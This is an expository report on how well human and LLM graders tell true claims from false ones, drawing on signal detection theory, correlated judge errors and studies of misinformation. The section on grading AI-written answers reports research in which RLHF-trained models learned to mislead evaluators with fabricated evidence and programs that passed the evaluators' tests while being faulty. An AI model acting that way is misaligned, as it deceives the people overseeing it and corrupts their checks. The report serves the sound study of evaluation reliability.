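| Share of the wrong labels that A agrees with | Measured H | Measured F | Measured d′ |
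|---|---|---|---|
| **20% (unrelated mistakes)** | 0.74 | 0.26 | 1.29 |
| **50%** | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 |
| **80%** | 0.86 | 0.14 | 2.16 |
| **100%** | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.56 |

A's score is too high whenever A agrees with more than half of the wrong labels. A perfect grader scores 2.56 in every row because it never agrees with a wrong label. So if two graders are tested against the same flawed labels, the less accurate one can score higher if its errors match those in the labels.

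Something like this seems to have happened in research on hallucination detection. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues tested six detectors, first with labels from ROUGE-L and then with labels from an LLM judge. ROUGE-L penalizes long answers, and it marked answers of more than 100 tokens as hallucinations whether or not they were true. Several detectors also respond to length. For answers from Mistral-7B, the correlation with length was 0.89 for Eigenscore and 0.80 for eRank. With ROUGE-L labels, these detectors scored better for flagging long answers as hallucinations, even when the answers were correct.

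The AUCs for Mistral-7B's answers to one set of questions show the effect:

| Detector | AUC with ROUGE-L labels | AUC with LLM-judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| **eRank** | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| **Eigenscore** | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| **Perplexity** | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| **Semantic entropy** | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Semantic entropy ranks fourth of the six detectors with ROUGE-L labels, which make eRank look excellent, and first with the judge's labels. Janiak and colleagues report a 45.9% drop for perplexity, but they divide by the lower score. Dividing by the higher score, as is usual, gives 31%. Switching labels had a much weaker effect for the other answering model, Llama-3.1-8B, where the average AUC of some detectors rose slightly.

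The judge's labels are better than ROUGE-L's, but some are wrong. In a sample of 200 answers labeled by people, 74% of those the judge marked as hallucinations were hallucinations, compared with 40% for ROUGE-L. The sample deliberately included many cases where the two methods disagreed, so these figures don't apply to ordinary answers. Wrong answers also tended to be longer, so length is a real clue. But in another test, repeating an answer's sentences, which adds no information, raised an AUC from 0.852 to 0.964.

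Language models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

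Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, treating its answers as the ground truth for the others. Models less accurate than the judge scored too high, because the judge marked a wrong answer right whenever it had made the same mistake. More accurate models scored too low. Stronger models are therefore hard to evaluate with labels from weaker ones.

### Majority votes

A majority vote corrects many of the graders' mistakes if those mistakes are independent. Three graders with A's error rates would each be right 80% of the time. Their majority would be right 89.6% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but only 80% of the time if they always made the same mistakes.

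*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates mistakes that come from the annotator, such as a habit of favoring one label, from mistakes that come from the claim, such as wording that misleads everyone. Adding annotators helps with the first kind of mistake but not the second.

LLM judges make many mistakes of the second kind. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority vote of 100 people. The judges' mistakes had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the formula for correlated labels given earlier, their nine votes were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges would never raise this number above 2.6.

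The majority of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time, even allowing for some sentences being harder than others. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, so unanimity was useful evidence but far from proof. However, people often disagree about these sentence pairs, and some of the judges' "mistakes" may be reasonable minority opinions.

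*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten judges comparing pairs of answers, whose votes were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Model family, prompt style and training seed didn't fully explain the shared mistakes, so a varied panel isn't necessarily independent. The cybersecurity check also shows that it is risky to trust a majority of models over an existing label. On questions where the models favored a different answer and the verifier investigated, the official answer was right nearly three times as often as it was wrong.

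### Estimating error rates without ground truth

Researchers can sometimes estimate graders' error rates even when nobody knows which claims are true. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that uses only the labels several graders gave to the same claims. It treats the truth of each claim as an unknown and finds the share of true claims and the error rates that best explain the graders' pattern of agreement.

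Let p be the share of claims that are false, and let grader j have rates H_j and F_j. If a claim is false, the chance of seeing a particular set of labels, which we can call L_false, is the product of H_j for every grader who answered "false" and 1 − H_j for every grader who answered "true". L_true is the same product with F_j in place of H_j. By Bayes' rule, the probability that claim i is false is

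q_i = p·L_false / [p·L_false + (1 − p)·L_true].

The calculation starts with a guess for each q_i, usually the share of graders who answered "false". It then re-estimates the rates from the guesses:

- p is the average of q_i over all claims.
- H_j is the sum of q_i over the claims that grader j called false, divided by the sum of q_i over all claims.
- F_j is the same ratio with 1 − q_i in place of q_i.

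The new rates give new values of q_i, and the two steps repeat until the numbers settle.

Everything depends on the assumption that, once we know whether a claim is true, one grader's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Multiplying the probabilities together requires this. It also explains how the method can work at all. Write J for H − F, and code "false" as 1 and "true" as 0. The covariance between two graders' labels is then

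Cov(1, 2) = p(1 − p) × J₁ × J₂.

Under this assumption, graders agree more often than chance only because their labels depend on whether the claim is true. Each pair of graders gives one equation, so three graders give three equations, which we can solve for each grader's J if we know p. To find p, we also use how often all three graders label a claim true.

Two graders aren't enough if they label only one set of claims, because their labels provide three independent frequencies and there are five unknowns: two hit rates, two false-alarm rates and the prevalence. With three graders, there are seven frequencies and seven unknowns. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two graders can be enough if they label two sets of claims with different prevalences. The second set adds three frequencies but only one unknown, its own prevalence, so there are six of each.

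This approach also assumes that each grader's H and F are the same on both sets, which may be false for LLM judges. In Valjakka and colleagues' four-way test, GPT-5-mini with the structured factual instruction wrongly rejected 8% of Llama-3-8B's correct answers but 21% of Mistral-7B's. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that a judge's error rates on one AI agent can't in general be applied to another.

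The calculation also can't identify which group of claims is false, because swapping "true" and "false" throughout fits the data equally well. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) follows the usual practice of choosing the version that agrees better with the majority vote. This works only if the majority is right more often than not.

Shared mistakes cause the worst failure. Suppose three graders all have A's error rates and half the claims are false. Two of them are copies of the same model and always give the same label, while the third makes unrelated mistakes. Dawid and Skene's method attributes all of the copies' agreement to the truth:

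| | True H | True F | Estimated H | Estimated F | Estimated d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Copy 1** | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.00 | Infinite |
| **Copy 2** | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.00 | Infinite |
| **Independent grader** | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.94 |

The two copies appear perfect and the third grader appears poor, although all three are equally good. The estimates fit the labels exactly, so there is no way to detect the problem from the data.

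Models from different companies learn from much of the same text. If a misconception is common on the web, many models may have learned it, and Dawid and Skene's method will treat their agreement as evidence that it is true. In Kohli's study, this method and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

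Running one model many times doesn't solve this problem. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that repeated answers from the same model were strongly correlated, and that the standard method then gave biased estimates and understated their uncertainty. The paper's proposed remedy, a parameter that represents the correlation, helps with a single model's repeated answers. But if every run repeats the same misconception, researchers still can't tell from the labels alone that it is false. They need to check at least a sample of the claims in some other way.

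### Agreement without accuracy

Agreement between graders doesn't show that their labels are correct, though researchers often use it to defend them. Two graders who label every claim true agree 100% of the time, and a judge that gives the same answer each time it is asked about a claim may be consistently wrong.

Chen and colleagues tested whether LLM judges that give consistent verdicts also notice changes that matter. Seven judges assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Some edits changed only the formatting, style or word order, which shouldn't affect the verdict. Other edits, which human annotators had confirmed made a claim stronger or broader, should affect it. They set each judge's threshold so that it kept its verdict after at least 90% of the harmless edits.

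On average, the judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed them after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict after 56.1% of the edits that mattered. The judges detected 38.3% of the edits that made a claim cover more cases, 26.2% of those that made it sound more certain, and 21.0% of those that removed a hedge such as "may".

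If we treat a changed verdict as a detection, H is 0.319 and F is 0.055, which gives a d′ of about 1.1 and a criterion of about 1.0. The judges could tell the two kinds of edit apart to some extent, and part of their apparent insensitivity came from strict thresholds. The study tested overstatement, so judges may be better or worse at noticing that a claim has become false.

Agreement with human labels can also mislead. Chen and colleagues trained simple programs on surface features of the answers in four public datasets of paired answers, where guessing would match 50% of the labels. The programs matched between 55% and 67%, with the highest figure on MT-Bench, whose labels are votes by people. In another dataset, RewardBench, the designers tried to prevent judges from scoring well just by preferring longer answers. They overcorrected, so always choosing the shorter answer matches 59.7%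 of the labels. These labels record which answer is better, not which claims are true, but the same check would be useful for a truthfulness dataset. If a program that can't understand the claims matches 67% of the labels, a judge's 70% match is little evidence that it can tell true claims from false ones.

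## How well people tell true claims from false ones

People supply the ground truth for much of the research on automatic graders, and they still check many AI answers. Psychologists have measured two similar skills. People are barely better than chance at telling lies from honest statements, and moderately good at telling false news from true news.

### Detecting lies

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 messages lasting about 52 seconds. The judges had no training or equipment and had to decide in real time. On average they were right 54% of the time. In most studies half the messages were lies, so guessing would have scored 50%.

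People recognized 47.55% of the lies and 61.34% of the honest statements. With lies as the signal, H is 0.48 and F is 0.39, which gives

d′ = −0.06 − (−0.29) = 0.23 and c = 0.17.

The hypothetical Grader A, which catches 80% of false claims and wrongly rejects 20% of true ones, has a d′ of 1.68. Someone with a d′ of 0.23 who saw one lie and one honest statement would pick out the lie only about 56% of the time. At that d′, replacing the lean toward "true" with a neutral threshold would raise accuracy in judging single statements by less than a tenth of a percentage point, because the evidence is too weak for any threshold to work well.

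Averaging over studies with different thresholds lowers the pooled d′. In studies where people caught more lies, they also tended to reject more honest statements, so Bond and DePaulo concluded that studies differ mainly in how suspicious the judges were. But allowing for the spread between studies would raise d′ by only about 5%.

Bond and DePaulo also give the average effect as a Cohen's d of roughly 0.40 and note that this is larger than most effects in social psychology. Cohen's d is easy to confuse with d′, but it usually divides the average difference by how much the judges vary, whereas d′ divides by how much the evidence varies from one statement to the next. If every judge beat chance by about the same small amount, Cohen's d would be large even though nobody could reliably spot a lie.

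### Judging news headlines

Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined 67 articles in which 194,438 people from 40 countries rated the accuracy of news. Fact-checkers had rejected the false items. People rated true news as more accurate than false news in 298 of 303 comparisons, with an average Cohen's d of 1.12. The lie-detection studies that used rating scales averaged 0.34, so people seem to be far better at judging news than at detecting lies, although the two analyses didn't calculate Cohen's d in exactly the same way.

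People also leaned toward rating news as false. On a scale from 0 (inaccurate) to 1 (accurate), false news averaged 0.36 and true news 0.60, so the ratings of true news were slightly further from the correct end. The standardized size of this lean was 0.32. Differences between average ratings depend on how people use the scale as well as on how well they tell true news from false, but Pfänder and Altay got the same main results with d′ and c in the studies for which they had individual answers.

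The lean is less well established than the discrimination. It was about 0.51 in studies with a four-point scale, 0.22 in those with only two answers, and close to zero in those with a seven-point scale. It was also larger when the headline came with a picture.

Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, found no overall lean at all. They pooled 256,337 judgments by 11,561 people in 31 American experiments. Participants were right about 67.24% of the false headlines and 68.51% of the true ones, which allows a direct comparison with lie detection:

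| Task | H | F | d′ | c | Expected accuracy when choosing from a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Detecting lies** | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 56% |
| **Judging headlines** | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 74% |

Sultan and colleagues estimate discrimination (d′) at 1.19, higher than the 0.93 calculated from pooled counts. Their model separates out differences between people and between headlines, which lower d′ when counts are pooled. Both figures are well below Grader A's.

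People probably judge news more accurately than they detect lies because news gives them better evidence. Pfänder and Altay point out that most signs people use to detect lies are unreliable, whereas false news often differs visibly from true news. False news tends to be more sensational and more politically slanted, and the outlets that people trust least publish more of it. A false sentence in a chatbot's answer may have none of these features, since the model writes its true and false sentences in the same style. People who judge AI claims without looking anything up may therefore score below the d′ of about 1 found for headlines.

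### Why the bias changes direction

People may set their threshold for believing a claim according to how many falsehoods they expect. Most of what people hear in conversation is true, so believing a speaker by default is sensible. But participants in headline experiments may expect more falsehoods, because many people distrust journalists and the headlines are often presented as social media posts, which people trust less than news websites.

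The social consequences of each error also differ. Saying that a person is lying is a serious accusation, as Bond and DePaulo note, while calling a headline false offends no one present. Participants in a misinformation study may also guess that the researchers want them to be suspicious.

Some of the difference may come from the items rather than the people judging them. The criterion c depends on both the judges' threshold and where the true and false items lie on the scale of evidence, so it can change with the researchers' choice of items. Suppose a researcher replaces dull headlines with surprising ones, and every item now gives 0.3 standard deviations more evidence of being false. People who keep the same threshold will answer "false" more often, and their c will fall by 0.3, although they have not become more suspicious. In lie detection, people look more deceptive when they have a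 strong motive to be believed, whether or not they are lying, so studies with motivated speakers can produce a lower c from the same judges.

Sultan and colleagues suspect that the choice of headlines partly explains why some studies found that people lean toward answering "true", some toward "false" and some neither way. Researchers usually take false headlines from fact-checking sites and true ones from mainstream outlets, and each kind of source selects what it publishes differently. A developer therefore has to measure human graders' bias on the kind of claim they will grade, rather than assume that they will be lenient because people believe speakers or harsh because people doubt the news.

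### Who discriminates better and who is only more skeptical

Sultan and colleagues estimated how personal traits and headline features relate to discrimination and to bias. Positive numbers in the last column mean a lean toward "true", as with c.

| Factor | Discrimination | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| **Older age** | +0.38 | −0.19 |
| **More analytical thinking** | +0.66 | −0.19 |
| **Republican instead of Democrat** | −0.42 | +0.12 |
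| **Female instead of male** | No clear effect | −0.07 |
| **More education** | No clear effect | +0.10 |
| **Headline suits the reader's politics** | No clear effect | +0.29 |
| **Headline seems familiar** | No clear effect | +1.03 |

Older people and analytical thinkers were better at telling true headlines from false ones and were also more skeptical. Women were slightly more skeptical than men but no better at telling true from false. A test that scored people by how many false headlines they caught would therefore give women a small advantage.

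If educated people are no better or worse than others at telling true headlines from false ones, but are more inclined to answer "true", they should accept slightly more false headlines than other people, and slightly more true ones. *Educated but easily fooled?*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release about the study, instead says that educated people are just as likely as others to fall for misinformation.

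In 2019, Pennycook and Rand argued that people fall for fake news more because of lazy thinking than partisan bias. They measured analytical thinking with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Batailler and colleagues reanalyzed Pennycook and Rand's two studies and found evidence of both lazy thinking and partisan bias. People with higher test scores were better at telling true headlines from false ones (a higher d′). Partisanship shifted the criterion, so people accepted more headlines that suited their politics, whether true or false. This shift was no smaller among people with higher scores.

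The evidence that analytical thinkers are also more skeptical is weaker. Batailler and colleagues found this link in only one of the two studies, though it was significant when they combined the studies. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* found that traits related to analytical reasoning were associated with better discrimination but not with a different threshold. For health claims, *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* found only small associations between personal traits and bias.

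Repetition affects bias more consistently than it affects discrimination. Batailler and colleagues reanalyzed two experiments in which people had seen some of the headlines before. In both, people rated familiar headlines as true more often, but discrimination fell clearly in only one. This matters for annotators who check many answers about the same topic, because a false claim they see repeatedly may start to look true.

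The way studies recruited participants and presented headlines affected discrimination as much as most of the personal traits did. Discrimination was 0.60 higher among participants from Amazon's MTurk, a marketplace for small online jobs, than among those from Lucid, a survey platform. It was also 0.44 higher in studies that named the source of each headline than in studies that didn't. Two human baselines for the same AI grader could therefore differ substantially just because the teams recruited from different websites.

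### Games that teach people to spot misinformation

If people can learn to recognize falsehoods, training might improve human graders. The best-known attempt is *Bad News*, a free browser game in which players spend about 15 minutes posing as a producer of fake news. They gain followers by using tricks such as emotional language and conspiracy theories. The game is meant to work like a vaccine, exposing players to a small dose of manipulation so that they can resist it later. A shorter game, *Go Viral!*, takes the same approach to misinformation about COVID-19.

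Early studies found that players rated fake news as less reliable after the game, but players who had become suspicious of all news would do the same. In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) used data from five of the published articles to calculate each player's AUC before and after the game. They measured bias with an index from −1 to 1. Its sign is reversed here, so negative numbers mean a lean toward "false".

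| Group that played | AUC before | AUC after | Bias before | Bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***Bad News*, first study** | 0.88 | 0.91 | +0.09 | −0.04 |
| ***Bad News*, second study** | 0.73 | 0.75 | −0.07 | −0.24 |
| ***Bad News*, third study, headline set A** | 0.75 | 0.78 | −0.21 | −0.36 |
| ***Bad News*, third study, headline set B** | 0.83 | 0.84 | −0.14 | −0.17 |
| ***Bad News*, fourth study, experiment 1** | 0.88 | 0.88 | +0.16 | −0.14 |
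| ***Bad News*, fourth study, experiment 2** | 0.74 | 0.77 | −0.05 | −0.20 |
| ***Go Viral!*, study 1** | 0.89 | 0.90 | −0.03 | −0.13 |
| ***Go Viral!*, study 2** | 0.86 | 0.89 | −0.05 | −0.21 |

Every group became more inclined to answer "false", but most changes in AUC were small enough to be due to chance. The first study had 13,564 players and a clearly significant gain, but Modirrousta-Galian and Higham discount it because its researchers invented the fake headlines and took the true ones from major news events, so the two kinds were not comparable. In the second study of *Go Viral!*, a control group's AUC also rose without the training, from 0.84 to 0.86.

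Still, AUC rose by an average of 0.02 across the eight groups and didn't fall in any of them, while the average for the five control groups barely changed. A rise of 0.02 corresponds to about 0.1 in d′, which is usually too small to detect in an experiment with 50 or 100 players. The results in the table are at least as consistent with a small improvement as with none, although the shift in bias is much clearer.

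An experiment with 1,002 participants in India then found a larger gain. All of them saw the same set of headlines before the game and a second set afterward, so the later headlines might have been easier. In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham repeated the test with 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for about half of them. Average AUC was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after. Easier headlines don't fully explain the difference between the two results, though, because the participants who saw the headlines in the original order didn't improve either.

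Each test had two true headlines and six false ones, so a person's AUC came from only 12 pairs of one true and one false headline. The original experiment had many participants, which made its result precise for those headlines but gave little evidence about other headlines.

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, answered the criticism with a much larger analysis of 33 experiments and 37,025 people, covering training videos as well as games. They found that both improved discrimination without making people more skeptical overall. One of the team, Sander van der Linden, had co-written the first evaluation of *Bad News*.

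In *Helping people spot misinformation*, a newsletter on the dispute, the psychologist Stafford says the new analysis moved him back toward thinking that the training works. He still has reservations because all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group, so adding more of them would not remove any flaw they shared, such as fake headlines with unrealistically obvious signs of manipulation. He also cites an independent 2024 study by Hoes and colleagues, in which people became more skeptical without getting better at telling true claims from false ones.

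The game now seems likely to produce a small gain on the kind of headline used in these experiments. It is much less certain that the gain carries over to other headlines. A test by an independent team, with dozens of real headlines of each kind, true and false, would help settle this. Seabrooke and colleagues suggest that the game's lessons may be part of the problem, because reputable newspapers also use polarizing language and the game hardly teaches players to recognize true news. Anyone training annotators to find false claims runs the same risk and can check for it by including true claims in the test.

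### Grading answers written by AI

AI answers pose an extra difficulty because developers may have trained the model to win human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to write answers that the second one rates highly. If people approve of some wrong answers, the first model can learn to produce more of them.

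Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models that are long out of date. One answered questions about passages averaging 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer, and the other wrote programs. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to check each answer against the passage, and ten students had ten minutes to check each program, which they could run. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

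The training barely changed how often the models were right. But on the reading task, when the reward came from a model trained on people's judgments of similar answers, the share of wrong answers that people approved (misses) rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, so H fell from 0.59 to 0.35.

That change alone doesn't show whether the evaluators had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose they had rejected 41% of right answers before the training, which would make d′ 0.46. If they rejected only 20% of right answers afterward, d′ would still be 0.46, and they would just have become more willing to approve any answer, right or wrong. If they still rejected 41%, d′ would have dropped to −0.16.

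Two other results help to decide between these explanations. Let m be the misses and f the false alarms, each as a share of all answers, and let r be the share of answers that are right. The evaluators' total error rate is m + f. They approve the misses plus all the right answers they don't reject, so their approval rate is m + r − f. Subtracting one from the other gives

error rate − approval rate = 2f − r.

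Since r barely changed, the change in f is about half of the change in the error rate minus the change in the approval rate. On the reading task with this reward, the error rate rose by 15.6 points, from 42.9% to 58.5%, and approval rose by 6.0 points. False alarms therefore rose by about (15.6 − 6.0)/2 = 4.8 points. The same calculation for all three of Wen and colleagues' tests gives:

| Test | Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF | Change in misses, as a share of all answers | Change in false alarms, as a share of all answers |
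|---|---|---|---|
| **Reading, reward from similar answers** | 41.0% → 65.1% | +10.8 points | +4.8 points |
| **Reading, reward from general chat preferences** | 46.7% → 70.2% | +8.4 points | −1.0 point |
| **Programming** | 29.6% → 47.9% | +14.4 points | About 0 |

A more lenient threshold alone would have reduced false alarms and increased misses. In the first test both increased, so the evaluators must have become worse at telling true claims from false ones, and they were wrong more than half the time. In the other two tests, false alarms fell far less than they would have if only the threshold had changed, so the evaluators had become worse there too.

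Evaluators kept trying after the models were trained. They still used the full three minutes on the reading task, and they wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs. But the trained models invented more convincing evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently. Some faulty programs passed every test an evaluator wrote, including one that passed only 26.8% of the full set. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being right instead of seeming right, wrong answers misled people far less often.

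The time limits probably mattered. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* found that people under time pressure were worse at telling true news headlines from false ones, but their overall tendency to call headlines true or false didn't change. The time limit was the same before and after RLHF, so it can't explain why misses rose, but people with an hour for each answer might have been misled less often by the trained models. Many annotators also work quickly, so the limits were not unrealistic.

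More time and AI assistance can help. In the DeepFact study by Huang and colleagues, accuracy on the hidden test claims rose from 60.8% when specialists worked alone to 90.9% when they ruled on challenges from AI systems. Since four-fifths of those claims were unsupported, these two figures limit what H and F could have been. If we count every label as either accepting or rejecting the claim, the possible ranges are:

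| | H | F | H − F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Specialists alone** | 51% to 76% | 0% to 100% | −24 to 51 points |
| **Specialists ruling on AI challenges** | 89% to 100% | 0% to 45% | 55 to 89 points |

The gap between H and F is larger in the worst case with AI help than in the best case without it, so the improvement was more than a change in willingness to reject claims. But the false-alarm rate could still be anywhere from zero to 45%, a wide range for a method meant to produce ground truth.

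The AI systems in that study were not trying to win approval for wrong answers. Wen and colleagues observe that researchers have tested few forms of AI assistance, such as written critiques or debates between models, on subtle errors that mislead people. An assistant can also learn to be persuasive instead of right, especially if it is trained on people's approval. A test of assisted graders therefore needs to include cases in which the assistant is wrong, and to count separately the errors people accept and the right answers the assistant persuades them to reject.

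### When false claims are rare

Nearly all of these experiments use about as many false items as true ones. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reexamines Bond and DePaulo's data partly because of this even split. But the overwhelming majority of what people see in daily life is true, as *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news* notes. The great majority of a good language model's answers are also true.

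Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are false and people judge the claims as accurately as they judge headlines. If they keep the same threshold for calling a claim false, they will catch 34 of the false claims and wrongly reject 299 true ones, so only about one in ten of their "false" labels will be right.

People usually shift their threshold when false claims become rare, but not far enough to minimize errors. With a d′ of 0.93, the criterion that minimizes errors is 3.17, where they would accept nearly every claim. The middle row below shows the results if people move halfway to that criterion, a distance chosen only for illustration.

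| Threshold | False claims caught, out of 50 | True claims rejected, out of 950 | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unchanged (c = 0.02)** | 34 | 299 | 315 |
| **Halfway (c = 1.59)** | 7 | 19 | 62 |
| **Fewest errors (c = 3.17)** | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Moving halfway cuts total errors by four-fifths, but the share of false claims caught falls from 67% to 13%. A manager who looked only at accuracy would think the annotators were improving, although their ability to tell true claims from false ones would not have changed.

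So people's H and F at work may differ from their H and F on a balanced test. As models improve and their errors become rarer, human reviewers may catch a smaller share of the errors that remain, even if those errors are no harder to spot. Telling reviewers that misses are serious, or penalizing misses in their pay, should move the threshold back, but it would also lead to more false alarms.

Developers can measure the problem by hiding a few claims already known to be true or false among the ordinary ones. The hidden false claims have to be rare too, or reviewers will come to expect them and become quicker to call a claim false.

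Another option is to let an automatic grader choose which claims people see. A grader with Grader A's error rates would send reviewers 40 of the 50 false claims and 190 of the 950 true ones, so about 17% of the claims they saw would be false instead of 5%. Reviewers would then have less reason to accept everything. But if claims that look false to the grader also look false to people, reviewers would find it harder to recognize that the 190 true claims are true. They would also never see the 10 false claims that the grader missed.

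## How language models perform as judges of truth

When the prompt contains good evidence, current language models tell true claims from false ones better than people judging headlines, though the models and people have graded different material. The models' thresholds for calling a claim true are less dependable. The same model can be biased toward "true" on one set of claims and toward "false" on another, and text that accompanies a claim can shift its judgment in either direction.

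### From a prompt to a label

The 2021 paper TruthfulQA trained a version of GPT-3 on human labels to mark answers true or false. Developers now usually give written instructions to a general-purpose model instead. The prompt contains the claim, usually the question it answers, a definition of what counts as false, and the permitted verdicts. It may also contain a reference answer, a source document or search results. The model writes a reply, and a small program called a parser extracts the verdict.

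Without evidence in the prompt, the judge has to rely on what it learned in training. Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, used GPT-5 mini to label data for a hallucination detector. It compared short answers with reference answers, but judged long ones from its own knowledge because the long-answer dataset had no references. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) found that models could settle many claims from memory alone. When the prompt included evidence, their accuracy depended on how the prompt presented it.

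Some model replies contain no usable verdict. Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 210 short science answers against checklists and got readable verdicts for only 180 (*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*). The 30 answers without one included every answer to two of the 15 questions. Dropping unreadable replies can therefore change the mix of claims in a test, while counting them as "false" raises both H and F.

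*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as a combination of model, prompt template, grading instructions, sampling settings, parser and serving software. Changing any of these produces a new judge, whose error rates may differ.

### Checking claims against a document

The two most advanced judges in Valjakka and colleagues' quiz test had miss and false-alarm rates of 11–15% when given a reference answer and a suitable instruction. Judges seem to do worse when they have to find the relevant passage in a document. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested three unnamed commercial models on 11 datasets in which people had labeled whether a document supports a claim. Two were decision models, which output probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text, and the third was a general-purpose frontier model. All three saw the document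 but no reference verdict.

If an unsupported claim counts as false, their average rates on a sample of 2,992 claims were:

| Judge | H | F | Balanced accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Decision model 1** | 67.8% | 10.5% | 78.7% | 1.72 | 0.40 |
| **Decision model 2** | 66.6% | 11.0% | 77.8% | 1.66 | 0.40 |
| **Frontier model** | 79.5% | 20.3% | 79.6% | 1.65 | 0.00 |

All three discriminate about as well as the hypothetical Grader A, whose d′ is 1.68. The frontier model misses about a third fewer unsupported claims than the decision models but wrongly rejects nearly twice as many supported ones, a difference that barely shows in balanced accuracy.

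Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore, a system that combines the three models and counts evidence against a claim only when two of them agree. On all 29,320 claims in the test, the system had a balanced accuracy of 79.5%, compared with 77.9% for decision model 1 alone. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but it seems to come from a threshold closer to neutral (c is about 0.08) rather than from better discrimination. Over the 11 datasets, d′ averages 1.83 for the system and 1.85 for the single model. If the equal-variance model is roughly right, decision model 1 could reach about 80% alone with a different probability cut-off.

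The averages also hide large differences between datasets. Decision model 1 had a d′ of only 0.56 on ExpertQA, a set that is hard for every leading system, and 2.54 on REVEAL, which tests steps in chains of reasoning. Its criterion ranged from −0.10 to 1.14. It was most lenient on summaries of full-length news articles, where it caught only 21 of the 57 unsupported summaries. Many of these had only one wrong detail, such as a time or a quantity, which a judge that reads a whole summary at once can easily miss.

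Judges also wrongly accept claims that a document doesn't mention more often than claims it contradicts. In *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), models checked claims about court decisions with the full text in the prompt. All but one were more than 90% accurate. GLM-4.7 accepted 1.2% of the claims that the decision contradicted but 9.6% of the claims that were absent from it. The exception, Llama-3.3-70B, was 81% accurate but accepted 48.8% of the absent claims. A judge's hit rate therefore depends on which kinds of false claim the test contains, and a single H for all of them may not describe how the judge will do on other sets of claims.

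### Do judges prefer "true" or "yes"?

A good deal of evidence suggests that language models lean toward "true". In *Beyond Consensus*, the judges that recognized over 96% of valid programming feedback and under 25% of invalid feedback had a criterion above 1.2. Using several judges didn't fix this. A minority veto, which lets a few dissenting judges reject an item, worked better than a majority vote, but it was still limited because individual judges seldom noticed invalid feedback.

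Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned the same way in Zhu's experiment, where it judged whether each answer contained each of ten points on a checklist. It accepted 10.4% of the points that were absent and rejected 0.1% of those that were present, so c was about 0.9. The corresponding d′ of about 4.3 is high but should be treated with caution, because the false-alarm rate is based on roughly one error in a thousand. Five of the 130 checklist lines produced 25 of the 85 errors.

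Other judges lean toward "false". In *Same Claim, Different Judgment* (2026), every model scored above 0.85 on false financial claims and clearly worse on true ones, though the bias was weaker in larger models. GPT-5.4 rejected about three-quarters of the correct quiz answers when instructed to treat unsupported details as hallucinations. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the instruction and the claims as well as the model, so no single correction for "yes-bias" would suit every judge.

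A lean toward "true" can also be too weak. In RAGTruth, one of the datasets that Hobbs and Hinson used, the documents support all but 7.8% of the claims. If both kinds of error are equally bad, decision model 1's best criterion on this dataset is about 1.10. Its criterion was 0.33, so it should have been more reluctant to answer "false".

Most tests can't distinguish a preference for "true" from a preference for "yes", because "yes" means that the claim is true or the point is present. A developer can separate them by also asking the opposite question. Suppose a judge has the following rates:

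| Question | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **"Is this claim true?"** | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| **"Is this claim false?"** | 85% | 22% | 1.81 | −0.13 |

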